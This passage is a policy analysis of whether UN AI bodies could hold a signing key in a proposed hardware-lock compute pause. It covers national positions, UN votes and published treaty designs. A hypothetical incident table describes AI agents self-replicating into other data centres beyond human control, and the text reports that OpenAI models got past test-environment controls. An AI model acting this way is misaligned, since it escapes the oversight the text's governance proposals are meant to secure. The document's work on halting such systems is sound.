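Buterin wants to be able to cut compute by at least 90 per cent, and on the same figures the UN would need both the United States and China to do that. A pause could stop at most 25 per cent of the computing power in these 500 systems without the United States, and at most 85 per cent without China. Either country could therefore keep the scheme below its target by staying out, whatever the Assembly decided.

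Together the two countries have 90 per cent, just enough to reach the lower end of Buterin's range without the UN or anybody else, at least in the largest systems and as long as other countries don't build many more. This is a problem for supporters of a UN key. Other countries have some leverage through ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, but the UN would have little to do with that either.

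### What the United States has told the UN

The clearest test of American opinion so far was the vote on the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

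The American explanation suggests that the United States would not accept a UN key holder. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to AP (2026). She was referring to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she said the United States would work with "like-minded nations" instead. She also said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She was objecting to a panel of 40 unpaid experts who are not allowed to recommend policy, so it is hard to imagine the same government letting them, or a similar body, shut down its data centres.

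Kratsios had similarly told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Eight days after the vote on the Panel, he said much the same at a summit in New Delhi and added that the Trump administration had said it "many times", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Axios (2025) concluded that if AI caused a disaster, the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to respond.

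The United States has taken part in the UN's meetings. It sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, where she talked about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Brookings describes this as taking part "at the working level", meaning that nobody very senior came.

By September, Kratsios had told the Security Council that rapid progress in AI did not justify a pause, or new international bodies to hold the technology back. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also quoted President Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". He wasn't answering Buterin, but the position he stated clearly rules out Buterin's scheme.

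American policy could change when the next president takes office in January 2029, or sooner after a bad enough accident. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote, Mills reports. But that resolution called for safe and trustworthy AI and a narrower digital divide, and a government can support those aims while refusing to let anyone abroad turn off its computers.

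### How far does China's support go?

China sounds much friendlier. It voted for the Panel's members, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that governments should set up a consensus-based global system as soon as possible, with technical standards and ways to respond to emergencies. He also wanted AI companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight. An emergency response could in principle include a pause, although he doesn't appear to have suggested one.

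If the system could act only by consensus, China could prevent it from stopping Chinese chips and prevent anyone else from starting a pause that Beijing disliked. So China's support for a UN system isn't evidence that it would accept a signer that could act against its wishes.

Fu Cong's other remarks were mostly about access. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He accused "certain major Powers", which can only mean the United States, of using monopoly to keep their lead. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, China had also asked it to treat capacity-building as a core issue. In October 2026 China published its Xiong'an Vision, which, according to Mills, calls for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Such cooperation would spread AI more widely, but Buterin's lock would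 at times take most of it away.

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with provisional headquarters in the city. Chinese officials present it as a platform for innovation and cooperation, so it isn't a rival candidate for a key. But China would have less need of a second organisation on its own territory if it fully trusted the UN to run AI governance.

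China has reasons both to favour and to oppose a pause. A worldwide halt would idle five times as much American computing power as Chinese, which might appeal to China because it is behind. But the halt would also keep China from catching up while it lasted. Whatever China's real motive, Washington would suspect it of wanting to idle American chips, and might reject a pause simply because Beijing favoured it.

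### The EU and the developing countries

Among the major powers, the European Union is probably the most natural supporter of an independent signer. It supported the Panel's appointment and said the Panel's legitimacy depends on its members' independence. In Geneva, Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU has a binding AI law, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, so it doesn't share Washington's dislike of binding rules.

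But the EU has asked the UN for good science and has not asked it to hold the power to switch off chips. In June 2026 the EU and Germany were also among ten new partners to join Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, which now has 24 signatories. The EU would have to weigh its support for a UN key against its access to American technology.

The developing countries in the Group of 77 and China want a larger role in making the rules. In February 2026, Uruguay's representative recalled the bloc's call for frameworks "that guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" and regretted that the United States had forced a vote. In Geneva, the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for funded commitments and measurable progress.

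A key held at the UN would give these countries more influence, but its purpose would be to take compute away at a critical moment, and most of them are asking for more compute. They might accept a pause if it came with a promise of fair access afterwards. That bargain would be sensible for them, but it would make an emergency measure part of a negotiation about development.

### The November vote

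In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42.

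The UK, Japan, Canada, Norway and Switzerland sided with the United States against the Russian draft resolution on AI, and the European Union also objected. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that China, India and Brazil voted for the draft. Nine months earlier, only two countries had opposed the Panel's members.

This was not a vote against the Panel. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The EU complained that the draft tried to influence another UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. Many of these governments were probably also reluctant to vote for any Russian text.

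Russia presented it as a contest. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations, and Sputnik headlined its story *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Critics of a UN signer expect this sort of politics, and here it arose over a draft that gave nobody any power over chips.

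Some governments outside these camps had practical concerns. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Countries that can't afford to attend a two-day meeting would struggle to supervise a key holder that makes decisions every week.

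Winning enough votes would also be difficult. A key would probably need a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, which means 114 votes in favour if 57 countries are opposed. To reach that total, supporters of the November draft would have had to win over 35 of the countries that abstained without losing any existing votes, and a signing key would be far more controversial than that draft. The Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

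### Did the autumn of 2026 bring a UN signer closer?

The autumn brought more international talk about AI safety than ever before, but most of the concrete steps happened outside the UN. The Security Council's meeting on 23 September was its first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. In the Assembly's general debate that month, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five mentions four years earlier.

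The Council kept returning to the subject. According to EconoTimes, a Microsoft executive told it in late November that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack. This supports faster decisions, and perhaps a standing key holder, but it doesn't solve the problem of the American veto.

The AI companies asked for more than Washington wanted to give. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both asked the Council for common standards and ways to report serious incidents. Amodei also asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for systems that would let states verify each other's AI. Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had called for industry coordination on the pace of progress.

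A verification system would be very useful for a pause, and the heads of two leading laboratories were willing to discuss such measures at the UN. But neither seems to have asked for an international body that could stop his own company's chips. Companies that want to slow down together may also prefer an arrangement they can leave.

The United States chose voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Both arrangements leave the final decision with American companies and give no part in it to foreign governments or the UN.

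The agreement between Washington and Beijing matters more for a pause. After Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports. The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal "narrow", and it is, but it connects the two governments that have 90 per cent of the largest systems' computing power and gives them a way to talk the next time a swarm of agents escapes.

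If the two countries ever agreed to limit compute, they would probably start from this channel. They could swap inspectors or build locks that need a signature from each side. Pax Silica, an American project, may supply some of the tools, because it is planning a system that records where chips come from as they pass through ports, starting in Panama. The UN has no part in the channel or in Pax Silica.

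The September declaration by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries went further. Mills reports that it called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release and raised the possibility of a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign it. The 22 signatories are the most likely to found an institution that could hold a key, but they have very little of the hardware that the key would control.

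### Could the other two keys make it acceptable?

The UN would hold only one of three keys under Buterin's scheme, and the two powers might object less if they held the other two. Nobody seems to have proposed this arrangement, but considering it helps show what each power would give up.

| Rule | Who could stop the chips | The likely sticking point |
|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | The United States, China or the UN, each acting alone | Each power could stop the other's chips, and so could the UN |
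| Any two must sign | Any two acting together | China and the UN could outvote the United States, or the reverse |
| One signature is enough | Only all three together | The UN could block a pause that both powers wanted |

The first rule, which is Buterin's, is less alarming than it looks because a state that refused to sign would stop its own chips too, so it would not refuse lightly. The UN has few chips of its own and would not have this reason for restraint, which is why the US government would want to keep it from holding a key.

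Under the second rule, the UN would have the deciding vote whenever the two powers disagreed. This is the role a neutral third party is supposed to play, and the one Lovelace most directly rejects in her statement, because she fears that authoritarian governments would influence whoever cast that vote.

Both powers might accept the third rule because it would protect them from having their chips stopped against their will. But it would also let the UN keep everyone's chips running in an emergency after Washington and Beijing had both decided to stop them. They would do better to sign a treaty with each other that leaves the UN out.

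Other countries might be more willing to install the lock, and less tempted to build large data centres without it, if a UN body held a key than if only the United States and China did. That cooperation would benefit both powers, but neither has much reason to make concessions for it while the rest of the world has only about a tenth of the largest systems' computing power.

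## What could the two bodies do for a compute pause without holding a key?

The Panel could give key holders urgent findings, define how to measure compute or danger, or help choose the key holders. Governments could use the Dialogue to begin discussing an agency that would hold a key. None of these four roles would let a UN body stop anybody's chips, so governments that reject a UN signer might still accept them. Urgent findings would probably help most, but the Panel would have to produce them in days rather than weeks.

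### Findings that signers must consider

If three institutions outside the Panel held the keys, their founding treaty could require them to read the Panel's latest findings before they withhold signatures or resume signing, and to publicly explain any decision that goes against the evidence. The scientists would describe the danger and the signers would decide what to do, much as the Montreal Protocol's experts evaluate requests before governments decide on them.

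Many signers would need the help. The Panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Without help, a signer from one of those countries might have to rely on what an AI company or the American government told it.

The Panel's mandate would need only small changes. Its members can already publish briefs, and a finding that describes a danger without telling anyone to stop the chips would comply with the rule against prescribing action. The Assembly would mainly have to ask for urgent findings and let the Panel consider military evidence. The signers' duty to read the findings would go in their own treaty.

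That treaty shouldn't make the signers wait for the Panel before refusing to sign, because a slow working group could then keep the chips running through an emergency. It also shouldn't require a finding before they resume, since the Panel could then prolong a pause by doing nothing. A workable rule might let the signers refuse at any time but have them wait up to 14 days for the Panel's report before signing again.

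The main weakness is that the Panel depends on other people's information. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns in its first report about developers testing their own systems, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. In an emergency, the best-informed developer might be the one whose agents had escaped, and it would have an interest in playing down the danger.

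Tucker and colleagues also criticise the Panel for smoothing over disagreements that its mandate requires it to document. A signer would want to know whether 39 members or only 21 thought that the agents were still at large. An urgent finding should therefore state how many members took each side and why.

### A hypothetical emergency, day by day

In the invented incident below, a signature is due every Monday at noon, all three signers must sign, and five Panel members are always on call.

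| Day | What happens | What the Panel can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | A company finds that AI agents it was testing have copied themselves into two other companies' data centres. It tells its government and the signers. | An annual report that is seven months old and covers earlier models |
| Wednesday | The signers ask whether people can still direct, constrain and stop the agents. | The five members on call start work |
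| Thursday | The company sends a summary but keeps its detailed logs. | A list of what the members still need to know |
| Saturday | Engineers have shut down 41 known copies. Another appears in a third data centre. | A draft, which goes to all 40 members |
| Sunday | The signers receive the Panel's finding. | Four pages: nobody can direct the agents, and nobody can show that the engineers have found every copy. 29 members agree and 11 think the remaining risk is small |
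| Monday | Two signers sign. The third refuses and publishes its reasons, and the locked chips stop at noon. | Further findings if new evidence arrives |

The three questions that the signers ask on Wednesday come from the definition of lost control in the September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under that definition, people have lost control once they can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop a system that acts on its own. This is practical for signers because experts can investigate each part separately.

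Stopping the chips would also stop any copies of the agents running on locked hardware. It wouldn't delete them, and copies on older, unlocked machines would keep running. The pause would mostly give engineers time to search.

The signers in this example were lucky that the company found the agents on a Tuesday. If a finding takes five days and incidents are equally likely to come to light at any point in the week, the next signature will be due before the finding in five cases out of seven. The signers would then have to either refuse to sign based only on a company's statement or let the chips run for another week.

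An annual report would be far too slow for this decision, because on average the last one would be six months old and the next one six months away. A thematic brief that took as long as the one in September would come about nine weeks after the first refusal.

Such a brief might still help the signers decide whether to resume. They could learn from it whether engineers had fixed the fault and whether other companies' agents had the same one. They would probably be under great pressure to restart the chips by then, so a brief after four weeks would be much more useful than one after nine.

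The September brief also shows that a careful finding can be hard for a signer to act on. The Panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also didn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. This is good science, but a signer has to either sign or refuse. The Panel's press release adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and a signer who took that literally might stop signing altogether.

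### A method for measuring compute or danger

The Panel could also write measurement methods that governments then made compulsory by treaty, as they did with the IPCC's inventory guidelines. Buterin's signatures work for every locked chip at once without metering, but governments would still have to define which hardware is "industrial-scale" and must carry the lock, and they would want to check whether a pause had cut compute by 90 per cent.

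Compute is the easier of the two to measure. Developers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, although the count depends on how precise each operation is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting both the total operations and their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, then using the higher figure. A developer then couldn't lower the count by choosing a convenient format.

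Any fixed limit on these operations would allow more capable models over time. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start (3 × 3 × 3). The Panel could propose a new limit in each annual report, which would keep up with a steady trend but not a sudden breakthrough.

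Danger is much harder to measure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors might prove that a model used fewer operations than a rule allows, or scored below a set level on a risk test, without showing that the rule dealt with the danger. If a treaty relied on the Panel's test, companies would also have a reason to aim at passing it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work hard to meet any condition that would lift a limit, regardless of the condition's purpose.

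This role would need a bigger change to the Panel's mandate than issuing urgent findings would, because the Panel may only assess existing research and a new test would be new research. The Panel would also need laboratory staff, or a partner that had them. It could more easily start by recommending a standard way to count chips and operations. It already reports each country's share of the largest AI supercomputers, so a common method would improve that work.

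### Choosing or checking the signers

The Panel could draw up a list of qualified candidates from which governments would elect the signers, as the World Health Organization does for three seats on the narcotics board. Its forty AI experts could probably judge a candidate's technical knowledge better than most foreign ministries. The Panel could instead review the signers once a year and report whether they had properly considered the evidence.

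Choosing or judging officials isn't research, so the Assembly would have to add either job to the mandate. The new work would also change the Panel's character. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the members at their first meeting that the High-level Advisory Body's work had been policy-oriented and theirs was scientific. Selecting the people allowed to stop the world's chips would be closer to policy. Oweke warns that bodies linking science and policy lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

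Conflicts of interest are the main weakness. At least six Panel members work for established AI companies, and they would help choose people with power over their employers' data centres. They could recuse themselves, but the remaining members might still prefer candidates who shared their views on AI risk.

Having the Panel nominate signers would be worse if it also gave them findings, because it would be choosing the people it advises. If it gave them findings and reviewed them instead, it would be judging people who might have ignored its advice. The Panel should therefore do only one of these jobs. Providing findings seems the better choice, because national science academies or a panel of judges could nominate signers.

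### A place to begin talks about an agency

The Dialogue could host a first discussion of an agency with real powers without a new mandate, and the 2027 consultations on "common understandings" would be a natural occasion. According to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*, the Panel's findings on the OpenAI incidents should inform the May 2027 meeting in New York.

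At the Global Dialogue, governments could agree on a one-sentence statement, such as that states need a reliable way to halt a dangerous AI system, and ask for negotiations to open at the review of the Global Digital Compact. They could cite the High-level Advisory Body, which thought more serious risks might one day require an institution with enforcement powers.

The two bodies could start less controversially by asking who can order a halt inside each country. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that governments need to plan how to stop AI systems already in operation as well as how to regulate them before release. It notes that the United States' Executive Order 14,409 recognises the risks of frontier AI and agents but doesn't say who may order a halt to a deployment. A government that hasn't decided who holds this power at home is hardly ready to give it to an international signer.

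The Dialogue could invite every government to name a responsible office and a telephone number that is staffed day and night. No state would have to give up any authority, and a future signer would need this list of contacts anyway.

Some people in the industry want more than that. *The Law of Stop* reports that in 2026 over 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The call came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got past the controls on their test environment.

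In this role, the talks could easily end with only a vague statement or none at all. The United States has already said that agreement on common understandings is unnecessary, and many other governments would rather discuss access to compute. The limit to non-military matters would also make it awkward to discuss an agency whose decisions affected armies.

### The Scientific Advisory Board's brief

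Governments that wanted to discuss such an agency would already have a short scientific paper from inside the UN, *Verification of Frontier AI*. Independent scientists on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, a separate body from the Panel, published it in 2025 with a disclaimer that their views aren't necessarily those of the UN. They use "verification" to mean a way for one party to confirm what another has done, such as how much compute it used to train a model.

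The scientists give five reasons for checking compute rather than data or algorithms:

- Developers can't do without it. The amount they use to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, which is 20 doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase.
- Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms.
- Chips are physical objects, so others can withhold them. Algorithms are easy to copy.
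- Inspectors can count operations, memory and connections between machines.
- Very few companies control the supply. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

The ability to withhold chips matters most for a pause. The Board acknowledges that it also makes compute politically contested, since some countries already control chip exports.

The Board calls a reporting system promising. A developer would notify its own government or "a designated international body" before training a highly capable model. The compute provider would check that notification before giving the developer access. The Board gives 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold, so smaller developers would have nothing to report.

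The system could then grow into licensing. Developers would have to register before using large amounts of compute, and suppliers might serve only certified developers from participating countries. Whoever issued the certificates would be authorizing compute, but for one developer at a time. This would be more selective than Buterin's key, because the issuer could refuse a reckless company without affecting hospitals.

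The brief doesn't say which international body should receive the notifications, and it doesn't suggest the Panel, the Dialogue or any other UN organ as a licensing authority. A UN office could receive notifications under a modest mandate because the work is clerical, but having it decide who gets a licence would raise nearly all the objections to a UN signer.

The Board's other option is hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to computing equipment. They could confirm facts about a training run without revealing the developer's secrets, which would help rivals who can't agree on an auditor. Some future versions might also prevent forbidden computations, and these would be the closest to Buterin's lock.

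Experts disagree about whether this can work between states. Optimists think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists think it is impossible. They may disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. A state with good laboratories could attack a chip far more effectively than an ordinary company could.

Buterin's lock does a simpler task than most of these mechanisms, because it only has to check a signature, not work out what the chip is computing. But it must also resist an owner who wants to remove it, and the pessimists' doubts about that apply here too.

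The Board lists other ways to cheat, such as hidden backdoors, smuggled chips and data centres rented in another country. States may also refuse checks that reveal where sensitive computers are. The Board therefore recommends an incremental approach, starting with developers' own reports and records that are hard to falsify.

### Who would decide in the published designs?

Several researchers have described what a separate agency or treaty might look like. They know each other's work well. Aaron Scher and Robert Trager took part in the discussion behind the Board's brief, and both are also among the writers of the Oxford report on verification, so their agreement about compute is less independent than it may seem. They differ more on who should make the decisions:

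| Design | Technical advice or checking | Decision to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A new technical body with a Director-General | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Harack and colleagues | States, using inspectors and a neutral data centre | Not given to a central body, since states keep control of their own hardware |
| Baker and colleagues | Six separate kinds of check, from chips to whistleblowers | Several parties approve any enforcement |
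| Finke | A new organisation that sets conditions for relaxing limits | The states that sign the agreement |

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Board's example threshold for reporting. It would also ban clusters more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴. Under the treaty, existing models could keep answering questions.

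American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it began. This resembles a 2-of-2 key for each run, with the two governments as signers. The technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour, but either country could veto the order.

The draft's emergency rule is its most useful idea for a key holder. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. A key holder could let a duty officer refuse the first four signatures and then require its members to confirm the pause. The officer could act within hours, and the members would have about a month to hear from the Panel. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

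Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules about computation in data centres but could after five years of serious work. For systems that detect and respond to AI emergencies, their answer is "no" today and "maybe" after five years. The Panel should therefore expect to write its urgent findings from incomplete evidence for some time.

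In one proposed scheme, a state's data centre would keep sealed records of its computations. Software in a neutral data centre would later check those records against the rules and show both sides only the result. The Panel could use these results without seeing military or commercial secrets, and would depend less on companies' own summaries.

Baker and colleagues worry that tools for checking compliance could also become tools of control, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This precaution would favour a 2-of-3 rule over Buterin's 3-of-3.

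Finke mentions that states could hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and withhold them to halt development, but he is more interested in how a limit should end. He finds that none of the treaties he surveyed, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, specifies conditions for ending its limits altogether. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

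He also considers a council of experts that would have to approve any relaxation. He doubts governments would like it, because they might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and would then see the council as a limit on their sovereignty. The same objection would apply if signers had to follow the Panel's findings rather than just consider them.

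As an alternative, Finke proposes asking the experts narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a particular list of technical problems. That would suit the Panel much better than estimating the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years. Its forty scientists are more likely to agree on whether engineers can stop a particular group of agents than on whether the world should risk restarting the chips.
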